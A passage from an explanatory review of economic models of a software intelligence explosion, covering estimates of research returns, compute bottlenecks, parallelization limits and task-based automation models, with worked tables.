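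In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI applied the Bayesian method to image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured effort by the number of papers published in each field. Chan and colleagues describe this measure as the number of unique authors, but in the original appendix it is the number of papers. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest.

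Chan and colleagues list the three 90 percent intervals without naming the fields: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The last must be for language models, since Ho and Whitfill say that field's interval is entirely above 1.

These intervals account for random variation but not for a poor measure of effort. Language models commonly use residual connections, a way of wiring neural networks inspired by work on image recognition, so counting only papers on language leaves out some of the effort behind their progress. But adding every paper on image recognition would count a lot of irrelevant work. If efficiency doubles every 9 months, for example, r is 1.3 with a narrow count of papers that doubles every year and 2.7 with a broader count that doubles every two years. Erdil and colleagues warn that the gap between narrow and broad measures is widest in new fields, where the narrow count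 grows quickly from a small base.

The measure of progress is also weak, because Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software efficiency improved at a constant rate. They suspect progress sped up when developers began training language models to reason at length before answering.

Forethought adjusted its estimate for what the historical data leave out. Improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools, might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might plausibly double it as well. This led to a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, which straddles the tipping value of 1, because researchers in a software intelligence explosion would no longer have a growing supply of computing power. Each of these adjustments is a judgement, and each is large enough to move an estimate of 1.4 either below 1 or far above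 it.

### Why λ can exceed 1

The λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01 in the earlier worked example are Chan and colleagues' averages of the central estimates for these three fields. In theoretical models, λ is usually at most 1, so 1.40 looks too high.

The explanation is that the data say very little about λ or β separately. When research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation requires only that

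λ × growth rate of effort = β × growth rate of A

Any λ and β with the right ratio fit the past equally well, whether they are 1.40 and 1.01, 1 and 0.72, or 0.5 and 0.36. With a single average growth rate for each field, the separate estimates therefore depend heavily on the ranges the modeller started with. Erdil and colleagues recommend very broad starting ranges, which needn't exclude values above 1. Ho and Whitfill agree that a λ above 1 is unrealistic, but hope that the ratio is still reasonably accurate.

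More data don't necessarily make λ and β easier to estimate separately. Erdil and colleagues had 67 yearly figures for US productivity, but productivity and research effort had risen so closely together that, for this purpose, the series was only about as informative as three independent observations. Their best fit had a λ of 1.33 (standard error 0.8) and a β of 5.4 (standard error 2.5). The ratio λ/β was estimated much more precisely, at 0.25 (standard error 0.06), provided that λ was positive.

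Even that condition was in doubt, because the data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort, as economists measured it, had no effect on productivity. Erdil and colleagues conclude that anyone who thinks more researchers drove US productivity growth must have reasons other than these data. There are good ones, since people have to do research to develop new technology, but an estimate of r for AI relies on them too.

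The ambiguity also affects forecasts. In the worked example, lowering λ to 1 while keeping r at 1.39 moved the asymptote from 17 months to 23. A λ of 0.5 would move it to 46 months. All three forecasts are equally consistent with the historical growth rates.

### Dividing the credit between labour and computing power

Research labour and computing power both grew quickly in the historical data. To estimate what labour could achieve alone, a modeller has to decide how much of the progress to credit to each.

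Suppose software efficiency rises 3.5-fold a year while research labour grows 1.6-fold. These are rough but realistic figures for language models in the mid-2020s, with labour adjusted for quality and duplicated work. Efficiency then doubles 1.81 times a year and labour 0.68 times. If labour growth caused all of the efficiency doublings, r is 1.81 ÷ 0.68, or about 2.7. If it caused only half of them, r falls to 1.3. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for labour that doubles every year, which is roughly its growth before the adjustment for duplicated work.

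| Labour's share of the credit | r if labour grows 1.6-fold a year | r if labour doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Half | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| A third | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With 1.6-fold growth, r exceeds 1 when labour's share exceeds 38 percent. Two people who agree on how fast software has improved and how fast the workforce has grown can therefore disagree about whether automated research would accelerate, if one credits labour with half of the progress and the other with a third.

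Ho and Whitfill tried to settle the split with figures from OpenAI. From 2022 to 2025, its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computation about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models improved about threefold. They weighted staff and computation by their shares of the research budget, because a company in a competitive market should spend on each input in proportion to its contribution. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, so computing's share was 59 percent. That share rises to about 75 percent if only research staff are counted and their equity is included, so Ho and Whitfill settled on two thirds.

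With those weights, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software efficiency, so r is about 0.96. That is the return when labour and computing power grow together. If only labour grows, the return drops to 0.32, because labour has a weight of one-third. Ho and Whitfill point out that the same correction would bring all their estimates based on papers below 1, lowering the central values from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

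The OpenAI figures leave out academic research, from which the company also benefits. Staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly in universities, so a broader measure of effort would give a higher r. But even if total effort grew at only half the rate measured at OpenAI, which would raise r to 1.9, the return to labour alone would still be 0.64.

The budget share is less reliable because it describes one company in one year, and spending measures an input's contribution only if the market is competitive and the company has chosen its budget well. The calculation also assumes that extra labour can always make up for fixed computing power to some extent. That assumption is disputed separately, and on the more pessimistic view an explosion would be impossible for any r. These figures are a serious reason to doubt that r is above 1 when computing power is fixed, but they are too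 rough to show that it is below 1.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Growing computing power can also inflate measured progress. Chan and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but modest gains in small ones.

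Suppose a new design halves the computation needed in a small training run but cuts it to an eighth in a run a thousand times larger. A study that follows the largest systems as they grow will record three doublings of efficiency, although two of them came from using the same idea at a larger scale. If computing power stops growing, the design keeps its eightfold advantage, but the advantage stops increasing. An r estimated while computing power was growing would therefore be too high for a period when it is fixed.

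Forethought adds that researchers may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale. With fixed hardware, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, where the easy improvements would run out sooner.

Two measurements of progress in image recognition suggest how much the choice of measure could matter. Epoch's doubling time of 9 months came from a statistical model covering systems of different sizes and levels of performance. OpenAI fixed one level of performance and tracked how much computation researchers needed to reach it. That amount fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means efficiency doubled about every 16 months. For the same growth in research effort, replacing 9 months with 16 would lower r from 1.4 to 0.8, from above the tipping value to below it. Some of the difference may come from the different periods the measurements cover, and Erdil and colleagues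 consider neither method fully satisfactory.

### From better training to more research labour

Most estimates of r for AI measure training efficiency, so applying them to the feedback loop requires an assumption about how much more efficient training increases research labour. Ho and Whitfill model research labour as proportional to A^c, where A is training efficiency and c is an unknown constant. Doubling training efficiency therefore doubles research labour if c is 1 and quadruples it if c is 2.

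With this change, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(cλ−β), so progress accelerates when c × r is above 1. An r of 1.4 is enough if c is 1, but falls just short if c is 0.7. If c is 2, an r of 0.6 is enough.

There is little evidence on the value of c. In image recognition, the efficiency of running trained systems doubled about every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, nearly the pace OpenAI found for training efficiency, so c could be close to 1 if all that matters is how many copies the computers can run. But developers usually use gains in training efficiency to build more capable systems. Chan and colleagues observe that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. If so, c could be well above 1, and estimates that treat capability gains as extra researchers would understate the feedback.

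### Returns that change over time

Even a perfect estimate of r would describe only the past, and physical limits must eventually bring r down. Forethought expects r to reach zero at those limits, but nobody knows how far away they are or how r will change on the way. Suppose r starts at 1.4 and falls to zero in equal steps over ten tenfold improvements in software. It would drop below 1 after software had improved about 700-fold. If most of the decline came near the limits instead, acceleration could last much longer.

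Timing matters for the same reason. Forethought argues that the sooner AI automates research, the less likely r is to have dropped below 1 by then.

A steady decline isn't certain either. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in two measures of cancer treatment rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. Ideas in a young field may get easier to find for a while. A new approach to AI could likewise raise r, though nobody can estimate that from the history of the current approach.

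### Experiments on the returns

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data, and that experiments are now the best way to improve the estimates. Computing power, training data, the workforce and algorithms all changed at once in the historical record, but an experimenter can change one and hold the others fixed.

One of their proposals is to give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much they improve AI software. This would directly address how to divide credit for progress between labour and computing power. The earlier figures were 3.5-fold growth in efficiency and 1.6-fold growth in labour. If computing power for research grew fourfold a year, and teams with a tenth of the computing power made progress 2.5 times as slowly, labour would account for about a third of the progress and r would be 0.9. If those teams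 were only 1.6 times as slow, labour would account for 57 percent and r would be 1.5. Both calculations take λ as 1 and assume that the contributions of labour and computing power combine in fixed proportions. Under these assumptions, an experiment precise enough to distinguish the two slowdowns could show whether r was above or below its tipping value.

Another proposal is to test whether algorithms developed in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers could find improvements through small experiments, and fixed computing power would limit them less. If many fail, or if the best algorithms show no advantage until the runs are large, researchers would need large experiments to find improvements.

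Another proposal is to measure how much software progress comes from better training data. Existing studies mostly analyse published results, where data and algorithms often changed together. An experimenter could train systems with old and new algorithms on old and new data, and compare all four combinations. If better data explained most of the gains, Ho and Whitfill might consider a software intelligence explosion less likely. They add that AI systems might improve data too, for example by filtering it or writing more varied problems.

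Cost limits all of these experiments. Testing whether an algorithm works at the scale of the largest training runs means paying for a run of that size, which few organisations can do. A short experiment with human teams can't show how a workforce of millions of AI researchers would perform, or whether the equation still holds when research effort grows a thousandfold in a few years. Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the question, and also suggest checking whether past improvements came mainly from laboratories with the most computing power or from the same few researchers.

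AI companies already have some of the missing figures. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computation for experiments, and computation for running AI researchers. Outsiders could then estimate the weights for several companies over several years, instead of relying on one company's budget for 2024.

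## Allowing for compute, experiments and limits to parallel work

Researchers usually have to train a model with an idea for better AI software to find out whether it works, and training takes computing power, or compute. If a laboratory automated its research and went from a thousand researchers to a million without buying chips, each one would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion expect that most of the million would be waiting for chips. An equation in which r alone determines the outcome leaves out this problem, because in it labour can speed up research without extra compute.

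The objection is weaker if thought can replace experiments. A researcher with little compute can plan each experiment more carefully, test ideas on smaller models or drop unpromising ones early.

### Trading labour for compute

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula from economics:

research effort = (γ × K^s + (1 − γ) × L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

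Here K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other and is unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's model. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows research effort as labour grows, with compute fixed at 1 and equal weights on the two inputs.

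| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 5.3 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 14 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| grows without limit | 2 | 16 | no limit | no limit |

When σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however many researchers there are. The ceiling is twice the starting level of research effort if σ is 0.5, 16 times if σ is 0.8 and 512 times if σ is 0.9. Doubling the compute doubles the ceiling.

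Whitfill and Wu put this formula into Jones's research equation to find when software would improve explosively on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, the familiar condition. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 2 with equal weights and 3 if compute has a weight of two thirds. Ho and Whitfill used this last case in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* to divide their estimates of r by three. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A human team of fixed size could then cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

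Progress can still speed up temporarily under a ceiling. In the earlier example, λ is 1, β is 0.72 and software doubles every 4.5 months. If automation suddenly provides as much labour as the laboratory could ever use and σ is 0.8, progress jumps to 16 times its old pace, then slows as ideas get harder to find. It returns to its old pace once software has improved 47-fold, which takes about eight and a half months instead of 25. With σ at 0.5, the speedup ends after a 2.6-fold improvement, which arrives less than two months sooner than it would have without the extra labour.

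### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and a company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying far more compute per researcher. When the price of labour relative to compute doubles, a sixfold rise in compute per researcher implies a σ of about 2.6, while a rise of only 41 percent implies a σ of 0.5.

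Whitfill and Wu's data cover Google DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all until 2024. They have one observation per company per year, fewer than 30 in total. The headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and don't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where possible, and otherwise from sources such as job postings and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the chips each company probably had.

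In their first specification, K is the amount of research compute. The estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour could easily replace compute and r would decide whether an explosion was possible. In the second, K is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest training runs, and the estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Allowing for errors in the data roughly doubles both standard errors, but the first estimate remains well above 1 and the second well below it.

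The same history can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose wages stay constant while the price of compute falls to a tenth of its earlier level, and a company responds by using 300 times as much compute per researcher. It now spends 30 times as much on compute for each researcher, which implies a σ of about 2.5. Now suppose the company's largest training runs have also grown 1,000-fold. An experiment at that scale costs 100 times as much as before, and the company runs 30% as many per researcher. It has cut back on experiments far less than their price has risen, as if it could hardly do without them, which implies a σ of about 0.26.

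Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different split for the same year, with 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not distort either estimate if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it could distort both if the true ratio changed over the decade. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

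The first specification has the better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out a problem with it. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate changes completely.

### Whether experiments must grow with the largest models

The two specifications differ in whether they assume that useful experiments must grow with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence unclear. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and more research could improve their methods.

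If researchers can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand experiments with the compute one full-size run would use. But Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed advantage like this raises the ceiling only once and doesn't change σ or the condition for an explosion. For progress to keep accelerating with σ below 1, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs.

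Small runs may also fail to reveal the value of ideas that, like the transformer, help only at large scale. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives the further example of mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each input. Automated researchers with small budgets for experiments might discard the next such idea.

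Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, but efficiency counts only up to the level of training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further has no effect until the company gets more chips. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation of the historical pattern, that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scales because compute was growing. If compute were fixed, researchers would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

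Better software could reduce the compute needed for the experiments themselves. If each doubling of efficiency halves the compute needed both to run an AI researcher and to test an idea, the two inputs grow together on the same chips. Neither becomes scarce, so the condition no longer depends on σ and is again that r exceeds 1. This holds only if developers don't use the same gains to build more capable frontier models. If they do, as Whitfill and Wu assume in their second specification, a near-frontier experiment takes up as large a share of the chips as before. A laboratory could avoid this by testing its ideas on models no more capable than last year's, if the lessons still applied to this year's.

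A laboratory can also choose its experiments better, a skill that AI researchers call taste. If each experiment produced twice as much progress, the ceiling would double, as it would with twice as many chips. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts and estimated that this kind of taste doubles with every 4.6 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index. One set of assumptions for the AI Futures Model, a computer simulation of AI progress, used about 8 points per doubling. Changing this to 4.6 raises the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes progress accelerate from 51 to 88 percent, though the result depends on an assumption about the parts of research taste that *TasteVal* doesn't measure. Cunningham and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026,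 up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

Nathan Lambert, who has helped to build open language models, was sceptical that AI would develop this kind of judgement. Lambert's article *State of play of AI progress*, published on Interconnects, describes language model research as messy work in which people explore the data, build intuitions and gamble on large runs. When Lambert's team trained Tülu 3, a small set of examples about following instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find that steady optimisation of a score wouldn't have produced. The results on taste have weakened this argument, although choosing between proposed experiments is easier than noticing something odd in a dataset.

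Lambert also doubted that companies would give automated researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of compute, because chips are scarce and most of them go towards fairly predictable gains for the next model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI later reported, in July 2026, that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share may have been tiny to begin with, and its growth doesn't mean that AI systems control the large experiments. Lambert argued more broadly that progress has depended too closely on growing compute to continue without it, and that argument is still unanswered.

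Some improvements don't need large experiments. Companies can find faster ways to run an existing model, or better ways to prompt it, without training a new one. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work like this, where checking a result takes few resources, but the possible gains from some of it are limited. If a program already runs at half a chip's theoretical maximum speed, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

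Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Estimating Idea Production* who now works at Google DeepMind, thinks the case for an explosion on fixed compute is still too weak. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo why they disagreed about superintelligence. Erdil said they disagreed mainly about whether AI could use a fixed pool of compute, and roughly fixed data, so much more efficiently that the feedback loop would run for many orders of magnitude before fizzling out, which might mean ten years of progress in six months. He gave this a 10 to 20 percent chance of happening within three years and put Kokotajlo's figure above 50 percent. His complaint about the evidence is fair, given direct estimates of σ as far apart as 2.58 and −0.10, but weak evidence doesn't by itself favour 15 percent over 50.

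### Limits that more chips would not remove

In the standard research equation, a λ below 1 allows for some duplicated work, but a large enough workforce can still reach any speed. With λ at 3/4, the value that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses for the economy as a whole, a million times as many researchers make progress about 32,000 times as fast. Trammell (2026) criticises the equation in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, using the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements in several rounds.

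*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also describes an alternative, which it credits to Trammell. If researchers first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide, each additional researcher helps less, and the growth rate might rise only with the logarithm of the workforce. Going from a thousand researchers to a billion would then triple the growth rate, even if ideas never got harder to find. If the workforce is proportional to A, growth follows the A × log A rule from the table of growth laws, which is faster than exponential but has no asymptote.

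In the 2026 model, Trammell adds a separate input called parallelization technology, which is the tools and methods for dividing research, coordinating it and combining the results. One example is Anthropic's system for running teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is limited by the raw inputs or by the amount that current parallelization technology can use, whichever is smaller. The speed of research therefore has a ceiling at any given moment, but better parallelization technology can raise that ceiling.

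If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the research inputs, the conventional result still holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but not indefinitely.

The following figures for these cases use the earlier equation, again with λ at 1 and β at 0.72, and assume that the ceiling limits research from the start. If the ceiling rises in proportion to A, the asymptote is 23 months away, and if it rises as A^0.85, the asymptote is 50 months away. If it rises as A^0.72, software keeps doubling every 4.5 months. So in Trammell's model, an r above 1 is no longer enough to predict an explosion on fixed inputs, although an r below 1 still rules one out.

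Trammell gives two reasons to expect such a ceiling in AI research. First, many computations in a training run can't start until earlier ones finish. More chips therefore allow more runs at once, but shortening each run requires better technology, such as faster chips. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and decide who should pursue what. Automation could make this coordination much easier at first, because copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. But copies also tend to have the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

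Buying chips can relieve a shortage of compute but not a limit on parallel work. Doubling both labour and compute always doubles research effort in Whitfill and Wu's formula, but in Trammell's model it adds nothing if parallelization technology is the scarcer input. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, partly because AI researchers can become more intelligent as well as more numerous.

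### Measurements inside laboratories

Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. The answers could help to distinguish a shortage of compute from limits to parallel work. Compute is scarce if extra researchers would add little but extra compute would add a lot, while the work is hard to divide if doubling both would add little.

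A survey like this would reveal much less about σ. With equal weights, doubling labour raises research effort by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent if σ is 2, and managers are unlikely to guess precisely enough to tell these apart. Multiplying labour by a hundred multiplies research effort by 2 in the first case and 30 in the second, a difference that would be easy to detect. No company can hire a hundred times as many people for an experiment, but it may be able to run a hundred times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour in experiments that randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets.

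The companies also have records that could replace Whitfill and Wu's fixed ratio. Several years of figures for experimental compute in each area of research would show whether it has grown as fast as the compute used in the largest training runs. Even if it has, that wouldn't prove that experiments had to grow, since a company with more chips may choose to run bigger ones. Ho and Whitfill proposed a more direct test, which is to check whether algorithms from small runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI systems for their own research.

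Trammell proposes measuring the limits on parallel work by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. At some group size, additional agents would mostly duplicate work or interfere with one another. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much investment in such tools raises that size. The experimenters would have to separate coordination problems from the growing difficulty of finding improvements, because a large group that exhausts the easy ideas in the first hour could look badly coordinated.

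## Allowing for research tasks that AI cannot yet do

Even with unlimited chips and perfect coordination, AI can speed up a laboratory only as far as people can keep up with the tasks AI can't do. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for its own research and development, in which AI completed 1 percent of the work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. Equations in which AI replaces researchers describe a company where this share has reached 100 percent. To model the period before that, economists divide research into tasks.

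Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this approach to AI in 2017, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, production requires many different tasks, machines gradually take them over from people, and doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the 2017 paper emphasised that the remaining human tasks could hold back growth, but noted that growth could explode if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

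### The ceiling on research output

Suppose AI can do a share α (alpha) of research tasks and people do the rest. If AI labour is unlimited, research output is

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the people could produce alone. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how easily more of one research task makes up for less of another, and is below 1.

When AI does half the tasks, the researchers can put twice as much effort into each remaining task, which doubles output. The abundant results from AI's half also partly make up for the scarcity of results from the researchers' half. With σ at 0.61, this roughly triples the doubled output, so the ceiling is about 6 times the human-only level. If AI does four fifths of the tasks, the ceiling is about 62 times that level.

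The value of 0.61 comes from a model of the whole economy. Tadepalli notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. If σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the US economy, the two ceilings drop to 2.7 and 10. With Anthropic's figure of 26 percent, unlimited AI labour would only about double research output, even if σ is 0.61.

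The supply of AI labour is always limited, so the next table uses Tadepalli's formula for a limited supply, again with σ at 0.61. It shows research output as a multiple of the human-only level.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human workforce | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 80% | 9.9 | 33 | 52 | 62 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 210 | 370 |
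| 99% | 11 | 101 | 960 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, raising AI labour from 100 to 1,000 times the human workforce adds almost nothing to research output, because output is limited by the people doing the other half. If AI labour stays at 10 times the human workforce, output never exceeds 11, the sum of human labour (1) and AI labour (10), however many tasks AI can do. Research output becomes very large only when both AI labour and the share of tasks AI can do rise.

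### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, built this model because in Jones's research equation, enough weak researchers can match any strong one. In the task model, extra copies of an AI system can't do a task beyond its ability.

Better AI therefore helps research through two channels. Efficiency is the research output that a unit of computing power produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all. When A rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η (eta) percent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ (mu) percent. The rest is Jones's equation, with research output R in place of the number of researchers:

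growth rate of A = δ × R^λ ÷ A^β

With staff and computing power fixed, AI labour grows in proportion to A^η, while the ceiling set by the human tasks grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Research output can't outgrow either of them for long, so it eventually follows the slower one. The growth rate of A keeps rising only if R^λ grows faster than A^β, so an explosion requires both

- efficiency returns, λη ÷ β, above 1
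- capability returns, λμ ÷ ((1 − σ)β), above 1

The efficiency returns are the r from the simpler equation, applied to the compute needed to run AI instead of train it. The capability returns measure how many times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If one of the two is 3 and the other is 0.8, progress eventually fades, as it does in the simpler equation when r is 0.8.

In this model, growth can be singular even though AI never takes over every task. If the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps halving, it never reaches zero, but the ceiling rises without limit. Whether an explosion occurs therefore depends on how fast AI takes over tasks.

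### Estimating the two returns

Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast efficiency grows. One, which gets half the weight, is based on the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, it implies that efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year. The other three measure training efficiency. The weighted average is about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings. Research staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

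This figure depends heavily on the choice of data, and just as much on the measure of staff. The science-test estimate alone would give 1.36. The lowest of the four estimates, which counts only improvements that work at any scale of training, would give 0.1. Tadepalli mentions that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23 percent a year. Using that rate would raise the returns to 4.4, but the simulations use a range that excludes such slow growth.

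Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon and estimates the rate of automation from it. The method assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. The estimate also requires the number of research hours in tasks of each length. Tadepalli assumes a Pareto tail, meaning that above four hours, each doubling of task length reduces the share of hours in longer tasks by the same factor.

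The calculation then takes four steps:

1. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli credits better software with 46 percent of this growth and larger training runs with the rest, so software alone would double the horizon about every 285 days.
2. In METR's tasks, the fitted tail has an exponent of 1.31. Each doubling of the horizon therefore lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.
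3. At that pace, the human-only share shrinks by about 69 percent a year, and with σ at 0.61 the ceiling on research output rises nearly 20-fold, or 4.28 doublings.
4. Dividing this by the 1.24 doublings of research staff gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

The time-horizon trend could slow considerably without changing the conclusion. With the other inputs unchanged, capability returns would stay above 1 unless the horizon took more than 15 months to double.

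The assumption about the tail is weaker because the data contain nothing like a research project lasting months. Only 15 of the 96 tasks behind the fit take longer than four hours, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. Fitting the tail from one hour upwards lowers the exponent to 0.52 and brings the capability returns down to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, has almost the same effect. Both changes together bring the returns down to about 0.5.

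The tail might also have a different shape. If there were a longest research task, AI could eventually do them all, and whether progress accelerates would depend only on efficiency. If 5 percent of the work always remained beyond AI, however long its horizon became, research output could never exceed about 2,200 times the human-only level, which would rule out an explosion in the model but still allow an enormous speedup. Length may be the wrong way to identify such work, because choosing a research direction can take a person an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a week of programming.

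Anthropic's figures allow a rough check that doesn't depend on task lengths. AI's share rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months, so the human-only share fell from 99 to 74 percent, and at that rate it would halve in a year. If software is responsible for 46 percent of this progress, it alone would lower the human-only share by about 27 percent a year, slightly less than the roughly 29 percent that the capability condition requires. By this company's data, then, capability is close to the threshold instead of well above it, though five months is a short period and the pace may change as AI moves on to harder tasks.

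Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The median capability return in the simulations is 2.01, well below the central estimate of 3.45, partly because the ranges for σ and the tail extend further down than up. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The more robust result is that efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80 percent of simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs would remove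 24 percent.

The model leaves out computing power for experiments, and it treats AI that surpasses the best people at a task as only more efficient at it. In the central estimate, cutting efficiency returns by about 6 percent would prevent an explosion, and Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow AI could target efficiency first. But the model's conditions for an explosion describe the long run, and progress could still be very fast for a while if they are not met. With AI labour at 1,000 times the human workforce, raising AI's share of the tasks from 50 to 90 percent increases research output about 36-fold, whether or not either return is above 1.

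### Feedback through hardware and the economy

All these calculations hold computing power fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) let it vary in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, advances in one research sector make research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

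Two feedback loops can sustain acceleration together even if neither could alone. Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for hardware, each too low on its own. If AI does all the research in both fields, doubling research effort leads to 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of computing power. The AI workforce is the product of the two, so it doubles 1.2 times, which is more than enough to keep progress accelerating.

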